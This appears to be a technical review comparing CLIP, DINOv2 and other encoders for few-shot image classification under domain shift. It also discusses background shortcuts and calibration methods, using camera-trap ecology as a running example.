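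The datasets also differ. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues did not test tissue slides, where CLIP did worst relative to the vision-only encoders. Satellite images are unusual, but many FMoW classes are ordinary places such as airports, so their names should be more useful to CLIP than "tumor" is.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues did not test support sets as small as the ecologist's. Their smallest iWildCam training set has about 3,900 photographs, an average of about 21 per species. They also chose each model's learning rate by its OOD score, so the figures are somewhat higher than a user could expect in practice, though this affects every trained model in the table.

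Fine-tuning a vision-only network is riskier with few labels. Fine-tuning on 3% of iWildCam lowered the vision-only network's OOD score from 13.9 to 9.7 but raised CLIP's from 15.9 to 18.2. The vision-only network started from a random head, the case in which Kumar and colleagues predict the most damage. DINO, whose head was trained first, gained from fine-tuning on an even smaller set.

### Rare class names and unfamiliar images

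Luo and colleagues compared ten starting models on FEWTRANS, a set of small tasks with no shift between support and test images. The newest vision-only model, DINOv2-base, averaged 85.3% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for CLIP. Six models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%, except for an older ResNet-50 at 68.9%. When the starting model was CLIP's image encoder, every adaptation method except a linear probe scored between 81.0% and 82.3%, so the choice of starting model affected accuracy more than the choice of method.

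The averages conceal large differences between subjects:

| Model and method | Fungi | Plant disease | Aircraft | Satellite (EuroSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 38.7% | 46.0% | 69.2% | 64.4% |
| CLIP, both encoders tuned | 54.8% | 77.2% | 78.8% | 88.5% |
| CLIP, text encoder tuned | 62.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% | 85.6% |
| CLIP image encoder, new head | 58.9% | 83.7% | 70.7% | 87.6% |
| DINOv2-base, new head | 74.9% | 91.8% | 70.3% | 87.7% |

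Luo and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness on fungi and plant disease to rare class names. Many of the fungi have Latin names such as *Achroomyces disciformis*. The plant disease names combine common words in unusual ways, as in "cedar apple rust leaf".

The names explain only part of the gap. On fungi, CLIP was 20 points behind DINOv2-base when it used the names, and still 16 points behind when its image encoder was given a new head that doesn't use them. Most of CLIP's deficit on fungi therefore comes from its image features. For plant disease, the gap shrinks from about 15 points to 8 without the names. We can't tell from these results whether DINOv2 has better features for fungi in general or just had more fungi among its 142 million pre-training images.

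Luo and colleagues list aircraft names such as "A340-600" as another kind that CLIP can't interpret, but using the names raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.8%. People often include an aircraft's model in a photograph's caption, so CLIP can learn names that are rare in ordinary prose. Measuring accuracy with the names is a better way to find out whether they help than judging how rare they look.

To measure the effect of rarity, Luo and colleagues computed a Zipf score for each dataset's names and compared it with the gain from few-shot adaptation. They report a rank correlation of $-0.881$. Zipf scores are higher for more common words, so this means rarer names go with larger gains, as their argument requires. They describe the result as a negative correlation between rarity and gain, which reverses the direction.

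The correlation is less informative than its size suggests. The published $p$-value of 0.0039 is consistent with a sample of eight datasets, although FEWTRANS has ten. Datasets with rare class names also tend to have low zero-shot accuracy and therefore more room for improvement. EuroSAT's class names are everyday words such as "river", yet tuning both encoders raised accuracy by 24 points on EuroSAT and only 16 on fungi.

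If CLIP's text encoder represents the class names poorly, it is the natural part to tune. Tuning it alone gave 62.5% accuracy on fungi, nearly eight percentage points more than tuning both encoders. An ecologist studying deer and coyotes probably doesn't need to do this, but one studying moths that have only Latin names might, and should also try DINOv2.

### Tests described as extreme domain shift

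In *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift*, Brahma and Biswas (2025) adapt CLIP to satellite images, skin lesions, plant diseases and chest X-rays. The "extreme" shift is between CLIP's pre-training images and these images. For each image type, the support and test images come from the same dataset, so the results are ID accuracies.

The MIST method gives each class two learned prompts because images in the same class can look quite different. In EuroSAT, some highways look more like rivers than like other highways, so a single text vector can't be close to all the highway images. MIST scores each class by whichever of its two prompts matches the image better.

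MIST also learns a range of values for each prompt instead of a single one. At every training step, it draws a prompt

$$\theta=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. For one prompt, $\mu$ stays fixed at the words "A photo" and training adjusts only the spread $\sigma$. For the other, training adjusts both. The random variation makes it harder for the prompts to fit the details of a few images. An extra loss term pulls each image towards the midpoint of its class's two text vectors, so that one prompt does not end up unused.

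These are the 16-shot accuracies, averaged over three support sets:

| Method | EuroSAT | Skin lesions | Plant disease | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.8% | 43.4% | 69.9% | 18.8% |
| CLAP | 83.0% | 49.4% | 78.3% | 17.5% |
| MaPLe | 92.8% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 13.9% |
| PromptSRC | 92.6% | 55.2% | 91.4% | 14.8% |
| MIST | 93.6% | 60.3% | 91.7% | 14.8% |

The three methods with prompts in both encoders scored about ten points higher than CoOp and CLAP on satellite images, and their lead was larger on plant disease. But on ImageNet, CLAP beat MaPLe and PromptSRC. A good classification head is enough when CLIP's features already separate the classes, but for unfamiliar images, changing the image encoder's output helps.

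MIST's lead is less certain. On EuroSAT and plant disease, it was less than a point ahead of the next-best method. It led by nearly five points on skin lesions, but accuracy there depends heavily on which labelled images are drawn. With one image per class, the standard deviation over three draws was 10.2 points for MaPLe and 3.6 for MIST.

More labels did not improve accuracy on chest X-rays. CoOp's accuracy fell from 22.8% with one image per class to 18.8% with sixteen, and no other method exceeded 18% with sixteen. For images like these, it makes sense to look for a different encoder before trying another way of adapting CLIP.

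*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* shows how much the best depth of tuning depends on the images. Its method, CoMuCo, trains two copies of the last part of CLIP's image encoder. One copy changes only the final module, while the other also changes some of the layers before it. CoMuCo combines their class scores with the zero-shot scores,

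$$s=0.2\,s_{\text{deeper}}+0.2\,s_{\text{last}}+0.6\,s_{\text{zero-shot}},$$

and uses penalties to keep each copy's scores close to the zero-shot ones and to make the two copies agree.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 encoder and sixteen shots, the shallow copy alone scored 65.4% and the deeper one 64.3%. On photographs of ten types of galaxy, the deeper copy did better, scoring 53.3% against 51.2%. Adding a penalty to keep the deeper copy's scores close to the zero-shot ones raised its accuracy on galaxies to 56.2%, although the zero-shot classifier got only 13.9%. The full method got 56.8%, so most of its benefit on galaxies came from the deeper copy and this penalty.

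With sixteen shots, tuning the whole encoder scored 9.2 points lower than tuning only the last layer, averaged over the paper's seven specialised datasets. With one shot, it scored 11.7 points lower. The paper describes a single learning-rate schedule, so part of this gap may come from a rate that was too high for the early layers.

In both papers, the rival methods also start from CLIP, so neither paper shows whether DINOv2 with a plain head would have done as well as the new methods. The FEWTRANS results suggest that it might have on fungi and plant disease.

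### Newer and specialist encoders

No published study seems to have compared CLIP with newer general encoders, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, or with encoders trained specially on medical or satellite images, using small support sets and a real shift between cameras, hospitals or regions. DINOv3 is a successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2 is a vision-language model similar to CLIP. Results for the 2021 DINO are a poor guide to how either would perform.

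Wildlife is partly an exception, because Jeon and colleagues found that BioCLIP 2 was highly accurate at many camera traps without adaptation. General CLIP did poorly on iWildCam, but the two studies used different species and measures, so we can't tell from them how much the specialist training contributed. Ecologists still have good reason to try BioCLIP 2 before DINOv2.

A specialist encoder may have trained on public benchmarks in its own field, so a high score on Camelyon17 or iWildCam could reflect contamination.

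### Choosing for a new project

The ecologist can compare starting models with little computation because each frozen encoder processes each photograph only once. The candidates might be CLIP, BioCLIP 2 and DINOv2. For CLIP and BioCLIP 2, the ecologist scores the zero-shot classifier with common names and with scientific names, then trains a head that starts from whichever names score better. DINOv2 can't build a classifier from names, so it gets an ordinary linear head. The ecologist tests every head on held-out traps, holding out two at a time as before.

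When two models disagree on 15% of the 480 photographs, with one right and the other wrong, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is at least ±3.5 percentage points. A two-point lead is therefore not a good reason to choose a more complicated model.

**The zero-shot model is the better choice** if no adapted model is clearly more accurate at the held-out traps. For example, if BioCLIP 2 gets 84% without adaptation and 85% with a trained head, the one-point gain is too small to justify using the head, which may have learned something about these ten traps that will be wrong at a new one. With only one or two photographs per species, the zero-shot model should be the default unless its accuracy is close to chance.

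**The vision-language model is worth adapting** if it recognises many of the species and a trained head adds, say, eight points at the held-out camera traps. The ecologist can then try fine-tuning the top few layers and averaging the resulting weights with the zero-shot weights. If the zero-shot model does little better than chance, as on Camelyon17, the ecologist should test the fine-tuned weights without averaging and loosen any penalty that keeps the head close to the text embeddings of the class names.

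**A vision-only encoder** is the better choice if its head is more accurate at the held-out camera traps. This is most likely when the class names are obscure or the pictures are unlike anything people caption on the web. With sixteen labels per class, leaving the encoder frozen is safest at first. If fine-tuning seems worth trying, the head should be trained before the encoder is.

**Labelling photographs from more traps** is the best next step if accuracy is high at the original traps and much lower at new ones. If the best model gets 88% on photographs taken at the original ten traps on other days, but 64% at new traps, the encoder can clearly tell the species apart and the problem is the small number of places. If the figures are 66% and 62%, accuracy is almost as low at the original traps as at new ones, so a different encoder or more examples of the species the model confuses would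 probably help more.

Both WILDS studies show that more labels from the same sources may not improve performance on images from new sources. When Vogt-Lowell and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on all of iWildCam's training photographs instead of half, its ID score rose from 38.7 to 42.6, but its score at new cameras stayed at 25.4. On Camelyon17, ten times as many labels from the same hospitals lowered frozen DINO's accuracy at a new hospital from 86.4% to 82.7%.

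A hospital that has labelled only its own slides can't make these comparisons because it has no second source to hold out. Its first extra labels should come from another hospital and serve as a test set. With 200 independent slides and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about ±5.5 points. That is too wide to rank similar encoders, but 200 slides are easily enough to reveal a model that is close to guessing on them.

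## Finding shortcuts and overconfidence

An adapted model can have good average accuracy and still rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature, such as the background, that correlates with the labels in the support set but has nothing to do with the class. The model can also be overconfident. For example, its predictions with 95% confidence might be right only 80% of the time. A shift in the test images can make both problems worse.

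### How often chance creates a shortcut

Suppose the ecologist has $K$ photographs each of coyotes and bobcats, and an irrelevant feature, such as a fallen log, appears in half of all photographs. The log separates the species perfectly if it appears in every coyote photograph and no bobcat photograph, or the reverse. The probability of this is

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^{2K}.$$

With 1,000 independent features of this kind, the expected number of perfect shortcuts is:

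| Photographs per species | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect shortcuts | 500 | 125 | 8 | 0.03 | practically 0 |

Adding labelled photographs rules out imperfect shortcuts more slowly than perfect ones. Even with sixteen photographs per species, about seven of the 1,000 features would match the labels on at least 24 of the 32 photographs.

The calculation treats every photograph as an independent draw, but photographs from one camera share a background. If all the coyotes come from one trap and all the bobcats from another, a fixed feature of the scene has the same value in every photograph of a species, so its chance of separating the species is one half whether $K$ is 1 or 16. With $m$ separate traps per species, $m$ replaces $K$ in the formula. Sixteen photographs of each species from two traps are therefore as likely to have a misleading background as two photographs,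 one from each trap. The same problem arises if a hospital's healthy slides all come from one scanner and its diseased slides from another.

Photographing both species at the same traps helps most. The log then appears behind coyotes and bobcats alike, so it cannot separate them.

Some backgrounds are correlated with a class. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Waterbirds dataset, in which about 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In a random support set from such data, with $K$ images per class, the background matches the label in every image with probability $0.95^{2K}$, which is 66% at four shots and still 19% at sixteen.

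### Shortcuts learned from the support set

*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) builds few-shot tasks with deliberate shortcuts. All the support images of a class share an attribute, such as a tree branch, that its test images lack. Where possible, the test images instead have an attribute from another class's support images. A captioning model finds the attributes. The score is the accuracy on the worst class in each task, averaged over 3,000 tasks.

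On *mini*ImageNet, a prototypical network's worst-class accuracy was 22.0% on ordinary one-shot tasks and 14.0% on one-shot tasks with shortcuts. With five shots, the figures were 52.0% and 32.1%. The extra labels raised accuracy on both kinds of task, but shortcuts still lowered it by more than a third.

Five-shot scores dropped by an average of 5.1 points across ten methods when the test images lacked their own class's attribute, and by 13.3 points when the selection also favoured images with another class's attribute, so a misleading background does more harm than an unfamiliar one. *SpurAudio* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sound recordings, where accuracy fell further as backgrounds conflicted more between classes. *MetaCoCo* (2024) found that most few-shot image classifiers it tested were not robust to misleading correlations of this kind.

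The networks that Zheng and colleagues tested were small and had no text encoder. For CLIP, the clearest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained on full training sets. They measured worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of a class and an irrelevant attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and most of the blond people are women. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, for CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder:

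| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 43.2 / 84.0 | 82.9 / 85.8 |
| Linear probe | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| CoOp | 58.4 / 90.8 | 23.9 / 94.4 |
| Debiased prompt tuning | 86.5 / 90.2 | 88.4 / 89.7 |

On CelebA, prompt tuning with CoOp raised average accuracy by almost nine points, but worst-group accuracy fell from 82.9% to 23.9%. The zero-shot classifier had almost no accuracy gap between groups, so prompt tuning must have learned a shortcut from the training images.

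CLIP had the Waterbirds shortcut before adaptation. Its zero-shot classifier had a gap of 41 points on this dataset, and CoOp narrowed it to 32. Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that prompt tuning makes accuracy on the minority groups decline significantly on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy rises in their results.

Their remedy, debiased prompt tuning, needs no labels for the background. Zero-shot CLIP guesses it from texts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Training then gives each image in group $g$ a weight

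$$w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\,e^{\eta(1-\bar p_g)},$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the group, $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct class there, and $\eta$ sets how much extra weight difficult groups get. Small groups and difficult groups therefore count for more. The image encoder stayed frozen, so its features already contained enough information to tell the birds apart on either background.

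Weighting can't help if a group is missing from the support set. A 16-shot support set drawn at random from Waterbirds has no waterbird on land 44% of the time. The ecologist would do better to look for a few photographs of coyotes in places where bobcats usually appear. No published study seems to have measured worst-group accuracy for CLIP adapted on 16 images per class, so it is unknown how much a few such photographs would help.

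### Shortcuts inherited from pre-training

Any shortcut a zero-shot classifier uses comes from pre-training or from the wording of the prompts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested zero-shot CLIP with the same birds on different backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found a larger gap for ImageNet's "baby pacifier" class, where CLIP's accuracy differed by 69.2 points between images with and without a baby. That figure is imprecise because ImageNet has only fifty validation images per class.

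Colour can mislead CLIP too. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. Accuracy fell from 81.02% on the ordinary test images to 51.25% on a set with varied colours. To build that set, they searched the web for every combination of nine colours and the 37 names, such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand.

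Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point drop to colour, but the new images also come from another source and include sketches and drawings. Some of the colour-object combinations, such as "green apple", are normal, which would make the measured drop smaller. Recolouring the original test photographs would isolate the effect of colour. Prompts that describe visual attributes raised accuracy to 85.63% on the original images and 55.09% on the new ones, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

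A gap in accuracy between groups of images can have causes other than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP on animal photographs divided into an easy and a hard set, which are meant to differ in background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share of errors that the analysis attributed to the background was nearly the same in both, at about 6%. The animals in the hard set may instead be smaller or less visible.

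### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its predicted class, and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions into $G$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_g-\text{conf}_g\big|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of predictions in bin $g$, $\text{acc}_g$ is their accuracy and $\text{conf}_g$ their average confidence.

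Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 photographs with an average confidence of 90%, and the model gets 48 of them right, or 80%. The other bin holds 40 with an average confidence of 60%, and the model gets 26 right, or 65%. The ECE is $0.6\times10+0.4\times5=8$ percentage points. Average confidence (78%) and accuracy (74%) differ by only four points because underconfidence in the second bin partly cancels overconfidence in the first.

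ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and it is too high on small test sets. With 40 photographs in a bin, the bin's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have some calibration error.

### What adaptation does to calibration

Wang, Li and Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, adapted CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16-shot ImageNet. These are the ECEs in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

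| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.86 | 2.44 | 4.88 | 8.34 | 3.51 | 4.79 |
| CoOp | 1.10 | 4.19 | 8.40 | 15.34 | 0.80 | 7.18 |
| CoOp with DOR | 1.64 | 1.95 | 4.97 | 11.07 | 1.58 | 4.89 |
| MaPLe | 1.13 | 2.56 | 4.88 | 12.42 | 1.06 | 5.23 |
| MaPLe with DOR | 1.46 | 1.89 | 3.96 | 11.08 | 1.37 | 4.58 |

CoOp improved calibration on ordinary ImageNet images but made it much worse on three of the four variants. Training with cross-entropy pushes the text vectors of different classes apart, which widens the gap between the highest class score and the others. Confidence therefore rises on all images, but accuracy rises mainly on images like those in the support set. On ImageNet-R, the fourth variant, accuracy hardly changed but ECE fell, so the zero-shot classifier was probably underconfident there.

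Wang and colleagues' remedy, DOR, penalises changes to the text vectors of nouns that are not among the classes. This limits the overall spread of the text vectors but leaves the class vectors free to move. It also raised CoOp's average accuracy on the variants from 57.7% to 59.7%. Holding the class vectors near their zero-shot values can instead make a model underconfident. Averaged over eleven datasets, KgCoOp had an ECE of 5.82 on the classes it had adapted to, compared with 3.07 for CoOp, because its accuracy rose while its confidence did not.

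Adapters have the same problem. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, also used 16-shot ImageNet and averaged over the four variants:

| Method (ViT-B/16) | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.15% | 4.78 | – |
| CoOp | 58.41% | 6.61 | 4.90 |
| TaskRes | 58.01% | 7.52 | 6.21 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.61% | 7.82 | 4.38 |

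They attribute the higher ECE to a wider logit range, the difference between an image's highest and lowest class scores. CLIP-Adapter's 6.5-point drop in accuracy probably also contributes to its higher ECE.

The rescaling method SaLS shrinks or stretches each image's scores until their range equals the range of the zero-shot classifier's scores on the same image. Suppose the adapted scores for coyote, bobcat and deer are 12, 9 and 2, a range of 10, and the zero-shot range is 5. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers the probability of coyote from 0.95 to 0.81. The order of the scores stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The method needs no labels, but it requires zero-shot scores for every image. Shrinking the range further makes the model underconfident. With a ResNet-50 encoder, halving the target range raised CoOp's ECE from 7.82 to 24.44.

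Fine-tuning the encoder can also harm calibration. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP on all of ImageNet. On shifted images, FLYP and head-first fine-tuning were more accurate than the zero-shot classifier but worse calibrated. The paper's own method, CaRot, trains the model partly to match a running average of its earlier versions, and improved both accuracy and calibration. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with sixteen images per class.

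### The 2025 work on covariate shift

In *Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models*, Khan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) try to improve accuracy and calibration together under covariate shift. Their method, CalShift, adds two penalties to CoOp. One is meant to make the model less sensitive to changes in the data, and the other to reduce its confidence in wrong answers.

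The paper's headline result is a relative reduction in ECE of up to 5.82%. On OfficeHome, ECE fell from 2.92 to 2.75 points. On ImageNet-A, it fell from 15.34 to 15.00, still far above the zero-shot classifier's 8.34.

The evidence has other problems. The results under shift come from separate models, each trained with only one of the penalties, so they don't show that combining the penalties improves both measures. The paper reports 83.7% accuracy for CoOp on 16-shot ImageNet, about twelve points more than other studies get with the same encoder. The confidence penalty, as printed, shrinks when the correct class loses probability, which is the opposite of what it is meant to do. SaLS or DOR is a better first choice for improving calibration under shift.

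No one seems to have replied to CalShift directly. The newest related work, *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), develops the idea behind SaLS. Its method, ZAEC, adjusts an adapted model so that the model's probabilities are, on average, about as spread out as the zero-shot classifier's. ZAEC had a lower average ECE than SaLS on the four ImageNet variants. However, the models in that comparison were adapted to unlabelled test images, so the result may not hold for models adapted on a support set.

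### Does a temperature fitted on ID data survive the shift?

Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one number, $T$, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and practitioners normally choose $T$ using labelled ID images. Unlike SaLS, temperature scaling rescales every image's scores by the same factor.

For zero-shot CLIP, a temperature fitted on one dataset seems to work well on others. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that about the same value suited one CLIP model across prompts and datasets. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports that a temperature fitted on half of ImageNet's validation images reduced calibration error on ImageNet-A for zero-shot CLIP, but not for other kinds of model. The earlier *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that better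 in-distribution calibration does not necessarily mean better calibration under shift.

CoOp's results show why a temperature fitted on ID data is unlikely to fix an adapted model's calibration on shifted data. Its ECE on ImageNet was 1.10, so a temperature fitted on ImageNet would be close to 1 and would leave the ECE of 15.34 on ImageNet-A almost unchanged. A temperature high enough to correct ImageNet-A would make the model underconfident on ImageNet-R, where it was already well calibrated.

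Oh and colleagues prove an upper bound on OOD calibration error that includes the ID calibration error, but it gives no guarantee in practice. Another term in the bound is the number of features divided by the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. The features have unit variance, so this term is always at least 1, but the OOD calibration error can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Checks for the camera traps

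The ecologist can quickly test for background shortcuts by running the adapted model on empty frames from each of the ten original traps. Cameras record these frames when wind moves the grass. If the model labels most of one trap's empty frames "bobcat" with high confidence, and most of that trap's support photographs show bobcats, it has probably learned to associate the background with bobcats.

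Swapping backgrounds gives stronger evidence. The ecologist cuts out 200 coyotes and pastes each onto two empty frames, one from a trap with many coyote photographs and one from a trap with many bobcat photographs. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste marks, so the marks can't explain a difference in error rates. Suppose the adapted model misclassifies 5% of the coyotes as bobcats on the coyote backgrounds and 18% on the bobcat backgrounds. If the zero-shot classifier's figures are 6% and 7%, the model learned the shortcut from the support set, but if they are 6% and 19%, the shortcut was there before adaptation.

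The remedy depends on whether the model learned the shortcut during adaptation or inherited it from the zero-shot model. For a learned shortcut, the ecologist can add traps, keep the model closer to its zero-shot weights, or use the zero-shot classifier. Removing an inherited shortcut requires support photographs that break the association by showing each species against several backgrounds, because staying close to the zero-shot model won't remove it.

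To find out whether more traps would help, the ecologist can compare support sets of the same size, such as sixteen photographs per species from two traps and sixteen per species from eight traps. If accuracy at held-out traps is much higher with eight, the variety of places matters more than the number of photographs.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group of images can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Useful groups include each species by day and by night, or in grass and in forest. Small groups can reveal only large failures, as with worst-domain scores.

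To check calibration, the ecologist should compare average confidence with accuracy at each trap. Suppose average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 88% at the original traps, but they are 86% and 64% at new ones. A temperature $T$ fitted at the original traps would correct the two-point gap and leave most of the 22-point one. It is better to fit $T$ on predictions for held-out traps, leaving one trap out of the fit each time to test the result. The gap matters most if people check only low-confidence predictions. If 500 unchecked photographs had an average confidence of 95%, the ecologist would expect 25 errors, but there would be 100 if accuracy were 80%.
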